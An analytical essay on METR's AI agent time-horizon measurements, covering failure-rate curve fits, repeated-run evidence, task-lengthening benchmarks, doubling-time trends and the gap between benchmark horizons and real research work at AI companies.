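The Weibull and logistic curves agree where METR has most of its data and differ by a factor of two at a 99% success rate. Ord puts the difference at a factor of 20 when the curves are fitted to all the results, so the size of the gap depends a lot on how they are fitted. Hamilton found that each curve fit seven of the 14 models better, and that the logistic was very slightly ahead overall. He estimates that telling them apart at a failure rate of one in 10,000 would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, while METR's enlarged suite has 228.

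Forecasts of when agents will reach 99% reliability therefore depend mostly on the choice of curve. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible in advance, but he concludes that 99% horizons are very uncertain.

### Why a curve over many tasks can't settle this

A falling curve doesn't have to come from a falling risk, for a reason Ord mentioned in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard. An agent has a half-life of ten hours on the easy tasks and 30 minutes on the hard ones, and its risk is constant within each kind.

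The agent succeeds on 59% of one-hour tasks, 47% of two-hour tasks and 38% of four-hour tasks. If these figures are treated as one survival curve, the agent fails in 41% of its runs in the first hour, 21% of the remaining runs in the second, and only about 10% per hour after that. The failure rate falls because nearly all the hard tasks have already failed and the easy ones are left, not because the agent becomes more reliable as it works. The same effect could explain why people seem to have an even lower k than AI models, since the human curve combines people of different ability.

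Tasks do seem to differ this much, since GPT-5 always solved about a third of METR's tasks near its horizon and always failed another third. If each attempt had been a coin toss, all six attempts would have had the same result on only about 3% of tasks, compared with about two thirds in practice. Across METR's data, Fithian and a co-author found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were unanimous. They predicted about 60% if the runs were independent.

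"Always" is a slight exaggeration, because METR makes only about six attempts at each task, and a model with a 90% success rate on a task would pass all six about half the time. Still, much of GPT-5's 50% success rate on two-hour tasks comes from a mixture of tasks it can do and tasks it can't. Retrying helps only with the third of tasks that it sometimes completes and sometimes fails. An employer who could tell beforehand which third a task belonged to would get far more reliable work out of GPT-5 than its 50% success rate suggests.

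### Running the same task twice

Zhao proves that the problem is general. Any logistic horizon curve with a slope b of 1 or less could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard but differ in difficulty, from tasks whose hazard falls somewhat, or from tasks whose hazard rises steeply. Measuring the curve better would not distinguish these cases. Hamilton's k below 1 sets only a lower limit on how the risk changes within a task.

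Repeated runs can show whether the hazard rises or falls during a task. In Zhao's model, each task's difficulty multiplies the risk of failure at every moment. Succeeding twice means surviving the task's total risk twice, which has the same effect as making the task longer. If the hazard is constant, two successes on a one-hour task are as likely as one success on a two-hour task of the same difficulty. If the hazard falls as the work goes on, the equivalent task is longer than two hours because the extra time is less risky. If the hazard rises, the equivalent task is shorter than two hours. In general, the equivalent task is 2^(1/k) times as long as the original.

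Zhao applied this to METR's public records, which hold about 41,600 runs on the older suite and 24,000 on the enlarged one. No model's 95% interval lay entirely in the range that indicates a falling hazard. The table shows results for three of the strongest models, using only pairs of runs that METR launched at different times, because runs launched together might share the same glitches.

| Model | Suite | Two successes on a 1-hour task are as likely as one success on a task of | 95% interval |
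|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Older | 74 minutes | 65 to 87 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Older | 81 minutes | 67 to 104 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Enlarged | 89 minutes | 73 to 124 minutes |
| Constant hazard | | 120 minutes | |

The five strongest models on the older suite all had intervals entirely below 120 minutes, which points to a rising hazard. This is largely METR's three-way split in another form. If GPT-5 always solved or always failed every task, two successes would be as likely as one, and the equivalent task would be 60 minutes. GPT-5's figure of 74 minutes is not far from that.

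The result is weaker on the enlarged suite. Across all of its tasks, nine of the ten strongest models still had intervals below the constant-hazard line, but none did on only the tasks that METR had timed people on. Any similarity between runs that the task's difficulty doesn't explain would also make the hazard appear to rise. METR never observes one task at two lengths, so reading the result as a risk that grows while an agent works requires assuming that a two-hour task is like the first two hours of a longer one. Otherwise, the result may only mean that difficulty grows faster than the time people need. Zhao says that METR's data can't distinguish these readings. The paper also has only one author, who used AI assistants for much of the mathematics and code and then checked the results.

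So Ord's February conclusion that hazard rates decline doesn't follow from the curves he relied on, though it could still be true. Hamilton's fits are still a useful summary of how success falls across METR's mixture of tasks.

Taking GPT-5's estimate at face value, its 99% horizon on one particular kind of work would be more than a quarter of its 50% horizon on that work. On the fitted curve for all tasks together, the 99% horizon is about 1/280 of the 50% horizon. If horizons double every 3.6 months, 99% reliability would come about seven months after 50% reliability in the first case and about 29 months after it in the second. Much of the 29-month delay would then come from mixing work that suits agents with work that doesn't.

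A steeply rising hazard would also create something like a boundary, because on a given kind of task the agent would rarely fail up to some length and almost certainly fail soon after. But the limit would differ between kinds of task, so the average success rate over many of them would still fall smoothly, and no single limit would separate agents from earlier systems.

### Making the same task longer

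An experiment that lengthens the same task in steps would avoid most of these assumptions. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of this sort, called HORIZON. It defines a task's length as the smallest number of actions that would complete it, so an agent's mistakes don't make the task longer. For example, buying wireless headphones under a price limit on a shopping site takes at least eight actions.

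The study lengthened tasks in two ways. The first was to add necessary steps, such as one or two extra permission checks in an operating-system task or two or three filtering operations in a database query. The second, used for web and robot tasks, was to combine several separate tasks into one request. The study tested GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025, on more than 700 tasks in four domains and collected over 3,100 runs.

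Success did not fall in proportion to the added work. In every domain it held up or declined gently at first and then dropped sharply. Web tasks collapsed after very small extensions, while operating-system and database tasks kept moderate success rates until later. The robot tasks, in which two simulated arms handle three coloured cubes, fell steeply from the first extension:

| Model | Shortest tasks | First extension | Second extension | Third extension |
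|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 family | 93% | 41% | 26% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 26% | 11% | 4% |

If every level had added one more piece of work as risky as the original, GPT-5's success rate would have gone from 93% to about 86%, 79% and 74%. Instead, each extension cut the success rate by more than half on average. The agent could not reliably do a few pieces of work together even though it could do one, so a per-step success rate measured on the short task is a poor predictor of success on the longer one. Forecasts that multiply high success rates from short tasks are therefore likely to overestimate success on long tasks.

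The robot test is unusual, however, because the model never saw the results of its actions. It wrote its whole plan in advance, as a list of movements and grips, and the simulator then carried the plan out, so the model could not notice a dropped cube and pick it up again. It lacked the feedback loop that makes a system an agent under the usual definitions, and the steep fall may show the effect of being unable to recover from mistakes. The samples are also small, probably 27 attempts for each percentage, since all eight are multiples of 1/27. The fall after the first extension is far too large to be chance, but the differences between the later levels might be chance.

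Selection could exaggerate the early drop on the web and operating-system tasks. Wang, Bai and colleagues started with tasks on which GPT-5-mini had a perfect score in a baseline run. Some of those successes were presumably lucky, and luck doesn't carry over to the extended version. Combining separate tasks also doesn't make a long task by METR's standard. In one example, the agent had to find out what customers thought of a brush and then look up the cost of two orders. A fresh agent could have handled any one of the three questions. The agent began by going to an address that didn't work, and when it saw the error page it went to the same address again.

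Wang, Bai and colleagues also sorted the failures by cause, using an AI model for most of the labelling. Prominent causes included bad planning, especially breaking a goal into the wrong sub-tasks, and lost or ignored information. If long tasks are different in kind, lost information should become a more common cause once a run no longer fits in the agent's memory. The researchers say the mix of causes shifts as tasks get longer, but this is hard to check because their main chart of causes compares domains, not lengths.

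They call the sharp drop a transition region rather than a threshold, and say that no universal breaking point exists. Even in this evidence, the clearest for breaks, the position of the drop changes with the model and the domain. One extra piece of work was enough to break the robot plans, while a database agent could handle several more filtering steps. A company could use such a break to decide how much of a particular job to give an agent at a time, but it would have to find the break again for each new job or model.

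## Whether horizons grew smoothly or in steps

If agents are a distinct stage, the best time horizon should jump when systems cross the boundary that defines the stage, whereas if agency is a matter of degree, the horizon should grow at a steady rate. METR plots horizons on a logarithmic axis, where every doubling takes up the same height, so steady doubling appears as a straight line and a jump as a break in it.

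### The pace of doubling

METR first found that the best horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and thought the pace might have quickened to four months in 2024. In January 2026, METR calculated the doubling time again on the older suite and on the enlarged one:

| Models released | Suite | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | Older | 196 days (162 to 223) | 3.6 times |
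| Since 2023 | Older | 165 days (129 to 211) | 4.6 times |
| Since 2023 | Enlarged | 131 days (107 to 161) | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | Older | 109 days | 10 times |
| Since 2024 | Enlarged | 89 days | 17 times |

Later estimates of the doubling time are longer than 89 days. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, from February 2026, gives about four months for METR's straight-line trend, and Faisal reports 3.6 months on the longer suite of November. So growth seems to have sped up once, around 2024, and not to have kept accelerating since. The comparison is rough because the suites differ and because the 89-day figure predates METR's March 2026 correction, which makes the trend slightly less steep.

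The periods in the table overlap. Since the figure for 2023 onwards is slower than the figure for 2024 onwards, 2023 itself must have been slow, and individual models on the enlarged suite bear this out:

| From | To | Horizon | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4o (May 2024) | 3.5 to 5 minutes | 27 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 5 minutes to 1 hour | 2.5 |
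| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 1 hour to 5 hours 20 | 3.7 |

METR's interval for GPT-4o's horizon runs from 3 to 10 minutes, wide enough that the apparent plateau followed by a leap may not be real. If the horizon was 10 minutes, the doubling times in the three rows would be about 9, 3.5 and 3.7 months, which is a single change of pace.

### A new kind of training or a faster trend

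Task horizons began growing faster at about the time of the first reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer. Developers train these models heavily with reinforcement learning. If this training began a distinct stage, reasoning models should follow a new trend line while other models stay on the old one. If it only sped up the existing trend, one gently steepening curve should fit all models.

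Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves on four measures of ability, including the logarithm of METR's horizon. It fitted each curve to the earlier data, forecast the next six months and checked the error, then added another AI model to the data and repeated the test. On three of the four measures, the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast.

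This is the closest thing to a stage in the horizon data, but it arrived with reasoning models, which belong to OpenAI's second level. The third level may also have contributed, since reinforcement learning can teach a model to use tools. Epoch AI warns that the split isn't clean. Over the same few months, developers increased reinforcement learning, had models write out their reasoning and used more computing power on each answer, so we can't tell from the data which of these mattered.

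Several gradually steepening curves also forecast each measure well individually, so the case for two lines isn't overwhelming. The fourth measure, built from a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. That fits the idea that the speed-up came from training on particular kinds of work, mainly programming and mathematics with answers a computer can check. However, WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, so a break in the trend could easily go undetected.

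The two explanations also lead to different predictions. If the faster pace came from companies shifting their computing budgets towards reinforcement learning, it should fade when there is little left to shift. Two years of doubling every 3.6 months instead of every seven would leave horizons about nine times longer than on the old trend, and growth would then return to its old rate. On a chart covering ten years, that would look like a step. METR's November figure of 3.6 months shows no sign of a slowdown yet.

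### Which curve fits

METR compared how well three curves fit the task horizons of models released between early 2019 and March 2025. A linear curve adds the same number of minutes every year, an exponential one multiplies the horizon by the same factor every year, and a hyperbolic one reaches infinity on a particular date. The exponential fit much better than the other two. METR also rejected a logistic curve, which starts like an exponential and then levels off, because growth had shown no sign of slowing. Until a logistic curve starts to slow, small differences in the data can greatly change the estimate of its ceiling.

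That comparison ended just as the faster period was beginning. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves to results from the enlarged suite, with models up to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Ability rises at a steady rate in one curve, which gives exponential horizons, accelerates in two others, and levels off in the last. All four fit almost equally well, but their forecasts differ. The levelling curve hardly ever reaches a one-month horizon, while the others eventually pass any length.

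METR's side replied that data going back to 2019 would favour the straight line or a slightly accelerating curve. The author then refitted all four curves with the older models included, and they came out even closer together. The models from before mid-2024 put a visible kink in the series that no single smooth curve fit well. The author wanted to try a line with a break around o1, the first reasoning model in METR's chart, but did not get to it.

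The record supports a bend in 2024 but provides little evidence about the shape of the trend after it. Forecasters who draw either a straight line or an accelerating curve from 2024 are choosing for reasons other than fit to the data.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

A change of pace can also come from the unit. Fithian and his co-author, Drew Nguyen, found the nearly flat difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes by loosening METR's formula, in which each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. The version they started from is

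log(p / (1 − p)) = a − β × log₂ t

where p and t are again the chance of success and the human time, a is the ability of the AI and β is the shared slope. They replaced log₂ t with a function of it:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − β × f(log₂ t)

The function f converts the time a task takes humans into a difficulty. Its slope can change but is never negative, and f is the same for every AI. In the fuller model, a task can also be harder or easier than its length suggests, tasks from the same family resemble each other, and repeated runs of one AI on one task tend to give similar results.

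They tested the models on task families held back from the fit, and theirs beat METR's formula on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from AIs of the GPT-4 era, whose horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of the new horizon estimates for those AIs fall outside METR's confidence intervals, while all the methods give nearly the same estimates for the strongest AIs.

The fitted f may be flat between 2 and 30 minutes because a task that takes a person 20 minutes instead of five just involves more reading and typing, which adds little difficulty for a model, but that is a guess. The horizon is the human time t at which f(log₂ t) equals a/β, so the same gain in ability lengthens it much more where f is flat than where f is steep.

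A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose each doubling of the time a task takes a human adds one unit of difficulty, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it adds a tenth of a unit. Suppose also that an AI developer improves its models by two units every year.

| The horizon grows from | Doublings | Difficulty to overcome | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds to 2 minutes | 3 | 3 units | 18 months |
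| 2 minutes to 30 minutes | 3.9 | 0.4 units | About 2 months |
| 30 minutes to 4 hours | 3 | 3 units | 18 months |

The models improved at the same rate throughout, but anyone following the horizon would see it grow slowly for a year and a half and then fifteenfold in two months, and might well announce that agents had arrived.

The flat stretch can't have produced the burst of 2024, although the best horizons crossed most of it as they went from about five minutes to an hour. METR's method assumes a straight line, so its published horizons don't speed up in the stretch as the horizons in the example do. When Fithian and Nguyen rescaled their estimates of ability alone, the result matched METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart therefore behaves like a chart of ability labeled in minutes, and the faster pace shows up in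 ability as well.

Because of the flat stretch, a much longer horizon can reflect only a small improvement in ability. Fithian and Nguyen also plotted each AI's chance of success on tasks of fixed lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours. At every length, the AI with a 15-minute horizon was only slightly better than the one with a 4-minute horizon. They don't dispute the exponential growth itself, which comes from the data and not from their model.

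Time horizons can also understate progress, since a model that stopped making silly mistakes on easy tasks could get a shorter one. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a test in which the analyst counted every failure of Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes as a success. This shortened the 50% horizon from 12 hours to nine, because the fitted curve no longer had to accommodate failures on easy tasks and could fall more steeply.

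The same analysis suggests that METR has overestimated the length of most of its longest tasks, since the extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Even cutting the best horizons by around 30% would remove only half a doubling, or about two months of progress, so these overestimates could account for only a small part of the acceleration.

### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

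Researchers had a similar dispute about language models before METR drew its chart. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Scores on some tests stayed near chance as models grew, then rose sharply.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the choice of metric might create many of these jumps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their point: exact-match accuracy jumps, while the probability that the model gives to each correct token improves smoothly. Take a sum whose answer has ten digits, all of which must be right:

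| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model that improves evenly can appear to learn arithmetic all at once. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simpler case, in which a score rises gradually with the logarithm of a model's size and a test reports only whether the score is above a pass mark. The reported result jumps from 0 to 1 at one size, although the score itself keeps rising gradually. Saying that agents arrived when the task horizon passed one hour applies the same kind of pass mark, set at 60 minutes.

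*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) found this pattern in longer problems. Across 19 models, scores stayed near zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, then rose suddenly. The researchers then scored each step separately and used the weaker models' results to predict those of the five strongest. The predictions were accurate for every intermediate step and failed only at the last one, which in one set of problems was a simple division. Smaller models can divide too, so the researchers suspect that small errors had accumulated over the earlier steps.

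The choice of metric doesn't fully explain the jumps in ability seen on some multiple-choice exams. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models saved at different points in training and replaced right-or-wrong scoring with two continuous measures, one of which was the probability the model gave to the correct option. Both still improved sharply once the model's training loss, its error in predicting text, had fallen below a certain level.

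*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others. Some of the remaining jumps appear when researchers train the same model several times from different random starting points, and some copies have the ability while the rest lack it. The average over many copies can still rise gradually.

Horizons seem to work in much the same way. A model's repeated attempts at one of METR's tasks mostly have the same result, so success on a given task often arrives abruptly between one model and the next. The average over 228 tasks rises smoothly because models start succeeding at different tasks at different times. A company that needs only one job done might see agents become able to do it within a single week, while METR's chart showed nothing unusual.

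### Growth without a length limit

Some forecasters expect horizons to grow faster than exponentially. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd gives the usual reason: an AI that has learned the planning and error correction it needs for tasks of several weeks should also be able to handle tasks of several months. Each doubling would then be easier than the one before, because going from one year to two might require fewer new skills than going from one hour to two.

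The arithmetic has a dramatic consequence. Suppose the next doubling takes D months and each later one takes a fraction r of the time of the one before. All the doublings together, infinitely many of them, take

D + Dr + Dr² + … = D / (1 − r)

If the doubling time D starts at 3.6 months and each doubling is 10% quicker than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 36 months. If each doubling is 5% quicker, it takes 72 months. The two cases are hard to tell apart in advance. After five doublings, the doubling time would be 2.1 months in the first case and 2.8 in the second, and that difference is well within the noise of METR's estimates.

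This would make the far end of the scale a distinct stage. A system with no limit on task length differs in kind from one with a hundred-year limit, even though a smooth curve would lead up to it. Reaching that stage would depend much more on having learned enough to keep going indefinitely than on starting to take actions.

In terms of Fithian and Nguyen's function f, a finite ability can give an infinite horizon only if f stops rising, so that beyond some length a longer task is no harder. The claim is in effect that f has another flat stretch, past the longest tasks METR has tried, that never ends. Fithian and Nguyen see no reason to assume in advance that f stays straight for longer tasks, but they think it could turn unusually steep as easily as unusually flat. It would steepen if projects of several months needed something that shorter ones don't, such as working with other people.

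The failure rates give the claim little support. An agent has an infinite 50% horizon only if its total risk of failure over an endless task never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69. A constant risk per hour eventually passes that total. The falling risk in Hamilton's Weibull fits does too, because it adds up to (t/s)^k, which grows without limit for any k above zero. Even the people in METR's data, with a k of about 0.37, would have a finite horizon. An unlimited horizon needs a risk that falls fast enough to keep the total from exceeding ln 2. Zhao found no model whose repeated runs pointed to a falling risk, though that result depends on the mix of hard and easy tasks staying the same at every length.

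The horizons themselves also don't show each doubling getting quicker. METR found that a hyperbolic curve was a poor fit for its data up to March 2025. According to Todd, Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend line at 50% success, but well inside the confidence interval, and on or slightly below the line at 80%. The doubling time fell from about seven months to between three and four around 2024 and hasn't clearly fallen since. Naam finds that the horizon at an 80% success rate on OpenAI's internal research tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

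None of this evidence covers tasks long enough to test Todd's argument, which concerns skills for multi-week tasks. The best models were only just reaching one week in late 2026. An AI that did all of its own development might also speed up progress by improving its successors faster. The growth of horizons would then accelerate even if long tasks were no easier than expected.

### Mythos as a jump or a steeper slope

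In November 2026 the question of whether progress was smooth or came in steps arose again over Anthropic's Mythos models, which are larger than its Opus models. The dispute concerned Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, not time horizons. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports what METR staff found during 11 weeks at the company, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

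METR estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. TheZvi explains that the public models alone are also consistent with a one-time jump at Mythos and no change in the rate of progress. METR's chart also includes unreleased Anthropic models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October. TheZvi thinks these models rule out a one-time jump.

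The later models matter because a jump and a steeper slope look alike at first. METR's faster trend is about 29 points a year, so the old one must have been about 15. After a single six-point jump, the index stays six points above the old trend line. With the steeper slope, it gains about 14 points a year on that line, so it is also six points ahead after about five months. Distinguishing the two takes models from well after that point.

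In *dprkay's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026), dprkay redrew METR's chart with different selections of models and found that a jump and a change of slope together fitted well. In this fit, progress after the jump at Mythos was 1.63 times as fast as before, or 1.69 times if the change of slope began ten weeks after the first Mythos model, to give Anthropic's researchers time to use it. dprkay found a jump hard to avoid because Mythos Preview was so much better than Claude Opus 4.7, but said that the error bars are very big and the whole pattern may be noise.

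The combined version seems the most likely, mainly because it doesn't need Anthropic's largest model to fall on the same trend line as its smaller models. But the evidence for any of these shapes is thin. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on reasonable analysis choices. At 1.1, there is hardly a change of slope to explain. The estimate fell to 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

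The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. Anthropic had accepted that its index was rising faster but credited human research, according to hugobowne in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for perhaps 80% of it by October 2026, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

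Drawing a claim about horizons from the index requires converting index points into doublings. dprkay takes steady growth in the index to mean exponential growth in horizons. A steeper slope would then shorten the doubling time, while a jump would multiply the horizon once. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* calculates 2.86 doublings for Mythos Preview in the two months after Claude Opus 4.6, which would take the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 87 hours.

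METR's rough estimate of 16 hours for Mythos Preview can't confirm the jump or rule it out, because a model with an 87-hour horizon would pass nearly everything in the suite METR used. Two weeks after the Anthropic report, METR found a doubling time of 3.6 months on its longer suite, which is no faster than the pace of 2024 and 2025. But that figure also covers other companies' models, and it may average over a period that began long before Mythos.

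## How horizons differ between benchmarks, domains and real work

If agency were one quantity, a model would have roughly the same time horizon in every kind of work. Most of the evidence so far comes from one kind of work. METR chose its tasks to capture the skills needed for research and software engineering, and a model that can complete a day-long programming task may not be able to complete equally long tasks in other fields.

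### Similar growth, very different lengths

METR's 2025 study *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the same measure to benchmarks that other groups had built. For many of these, METR had only each model's overall score and a rough idea of how long the tasks take people, so it calculated the horizon that would produce that score. Suppose a third of a benchmark's tasks take people 5 minutes, a third 20 minutes and a third 80 minutes. A model that scores 50% overall has a horizon of 20 minutes, because its successes on the short tasks balance its failures on the long ones. The method is crude, and METR treated any single benchmark's result as noisy.

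| Kind of work | Best 50% horizon in mid-2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, competition maths, science questions | About 1 to 3 hours or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer by looking at the screen and clicking | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Not comparable | About 0.6 doublings a year |

A model with a two-hour horizon in software would have had a horizon of one to three minutes on tasks that require clicking through a website. People see and point easily, so even a fiddly job on a website takes them little time.

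At 3.6 months per doubling, a gap of 40 to 100 times is one and a half to two years of progress. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of work. If the horizons for two kinds of work differed by a factor of 1,000, agents would reach any given task length in one about three years before the other. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the date by only eight to twelve months, so the kind of work can matter much more than the required success rate.

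The similar growth rates are the best evidence that the horizons reflect a common quantity. If the same improvement in models lengthens every horizon by about the same factor, one trend could describe them all, even though their lengths differ. The self-driving result is evidence against this, but driving doesn't fit the measure well. A new driver could take over at any junction, so an hour's drive isn't clearly one task under METR's rule.

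The similarity may also have ended since mid-2025, because the speed-up that Epoch AI measured came mainly in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work whose answers are harder to check.

### When people judge the whole result

A horizon also depends on how success is judged. In August 2025, METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. It scored the work with tests that the projects' own programmers had written, and separately had people read each whole contribution and decide whether the project could accept it as it stood.

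The agent passed the tests on seven of the 18 tasks (38%), but none of those solutions was ready to use. The code mostly worked, but it had problems with documentation, formatting or the tests that should have come with it. Fixing a solution that passed would have taken a person roughly 26 minutes, about a third of the time needed to do the task from scratch.

Seven solutions is a very small sample. If a third of the agent's passing solutions were usable, all seven would still be unusable about one time in 17. METR later asked software maintainers to review solutions that had passed SWE-bench's tests, and they rejected about half. That rejection rate is probably a better guide to the size of the effect than zero usable solutions out of seven.

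Rejecting half of the passing solutions could shorten a horizon considerably. If maintainers rejected half at every task length, even an agent that passed all its tests would succeed only half the time. Its success curve would never rise above 50%, so it would have no 50% horizon. Maintainers presumably accept most one-line fixes and reject more of the large changes, so the horizon would shrink but not disappear.

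Kwa and colleagues at METR listed ways in which their tasks differ from real ones, and Witkin quotes that list against them in *Against the METR graph*. Automatic scoring limits how open-ended a task can be and how much it can depend on value judgments. The agent never has to coordinate or compete with other agents, rarely has to conserve a limited resource, and seldom faces serious consequences for a mistake.

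Each item on the list makes METR's tasks easier than ordinary work of the same length, which is a good reason to expect shorter horizons outside the benchmark. Witkin goes further and concludes that the graph is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. That seems too strong, since a model that fixes a fault in working code has done something an employer would pay for.

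### Evaluations and philosophical arguments

In its November 2026 update, METR tested models on some of this harder work, as well as on the longer software tasks that gave the best models a horizon of about a work week. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, describes two of the harder tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers judged none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

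It is hard to train AI systems to design new evaluations or to object to philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning needs a reward soon after the attempt. A computer can supply one by running a program or checking a sum, but nobody can tell as quickly whether a new evaluation will teach researchers anything or whether an objection to an argument is a good one.

METR's staff design evaluations for a living, so they know what makes one useful, but they may also be stricter than most employers. Because the result was zero, the test doesn't show how close the models came and can't yet show whether they are improving. A good evaluation can also take a person a long time to design, so the models may have failed partly because the task was long. Scoring an argument takes much less time, so the philosophical test is better evidence that judgment is a difficulty separate from task length.

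Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is about to join the faculty at the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations. He wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and thought a fuller understanding would take much more work.

OpenAI's researchers give a similar account of who supplies the judgment. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), they credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, researchers working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The gap in judgment may be closing in places, but researchers who worked on later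 stages of training still credited every idea they named to people.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI's figures for its own research avoid some of the benchmark's problems because they come from work that its researchers wanted done. OpenAI estimated that the success rate rose between March and October 2026 from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

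The rates differ much more between kinds of work than between these two lengths:

| Kind of work | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users) | 25% |

The figures for technical questions and training environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader groups of tasks between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

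Some of the spread may come from length, since answering a question probably takes less time than writing a serving system. But a model whose success falls from 46% to 35% when the work doubles in length would need several doublings to fall from 79% to 25%. The consequences of failure also differ. An agent that misreads a training run can look again, while one that launches a run badly wastes computing time. Serving code also has to work with many other systems. These differences resemble those Kwa and colleagues listed, although we can't tell from OpenAI's figures which of them matters.

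The numbers also depend on what OpenAI counts as success. TechRadar describes the November figures as tasks completed without human intervention. In the company's September report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The same runs would give quite different success rates depending on whether a company needs the agent to finish alone or is willing to answer a question halfway through.

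The two success rates for October are enough to estimate a horizon with METR's curve. This takes the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, about 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes, and finds the curve that passes through both points:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

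The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, somewhat slower than on METR's suite, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. But the 80% figures are sensitive to small changes in success rates because they are far shorter than the shortest task in the data. If the October success rates were 48% and 33%, the 80% horizon would be 34 minutes, and if they were 44% and 37%, it would be less than four minutes. In both cases, the 50% horizon would stay between about an hour and a half and just over two and a half hours.

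### Naam's 16 minutes

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues most directly that benchmark horizons mislead people about real work. He estimates that AI models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon.

For comparison, he uses a rule of thumb that links the Epoch Capabilities Index to METR's results, in which every five points on the index double the 80% horizon. The rule gives a horizon of nearly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times longer than the one he finds, and about six hours for Google, 41 times longer than the one he finds.

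Part of the gap comes from the rule itself. Claude Mythos Preview had the best 80% horizon on METR's chart in early 2026, which Naam gives as four hours, so the nine-hour figure is an extrapolation to later models. OpenAI's 16 minutes is a fifteenth of four hours, or about a twelfth of the model's horizon if that was 3 hours 6 minutes. Both comparisons are somewhat unfair because OpenAI's researchers had newer models by October.

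The larger problem is that the two sets of hours may belong to different people, since METR times newcomers to a project and OpenAI's researchers know their own code. Naam replies that an expert's advantage, estimated at up to ten times, is much smaller than his gaps. It still removes a lot of them, and if it is anywhere near the 5 to 18 times that Kwa and colleagues found on METR's own software, the remaining gap could be quite small:

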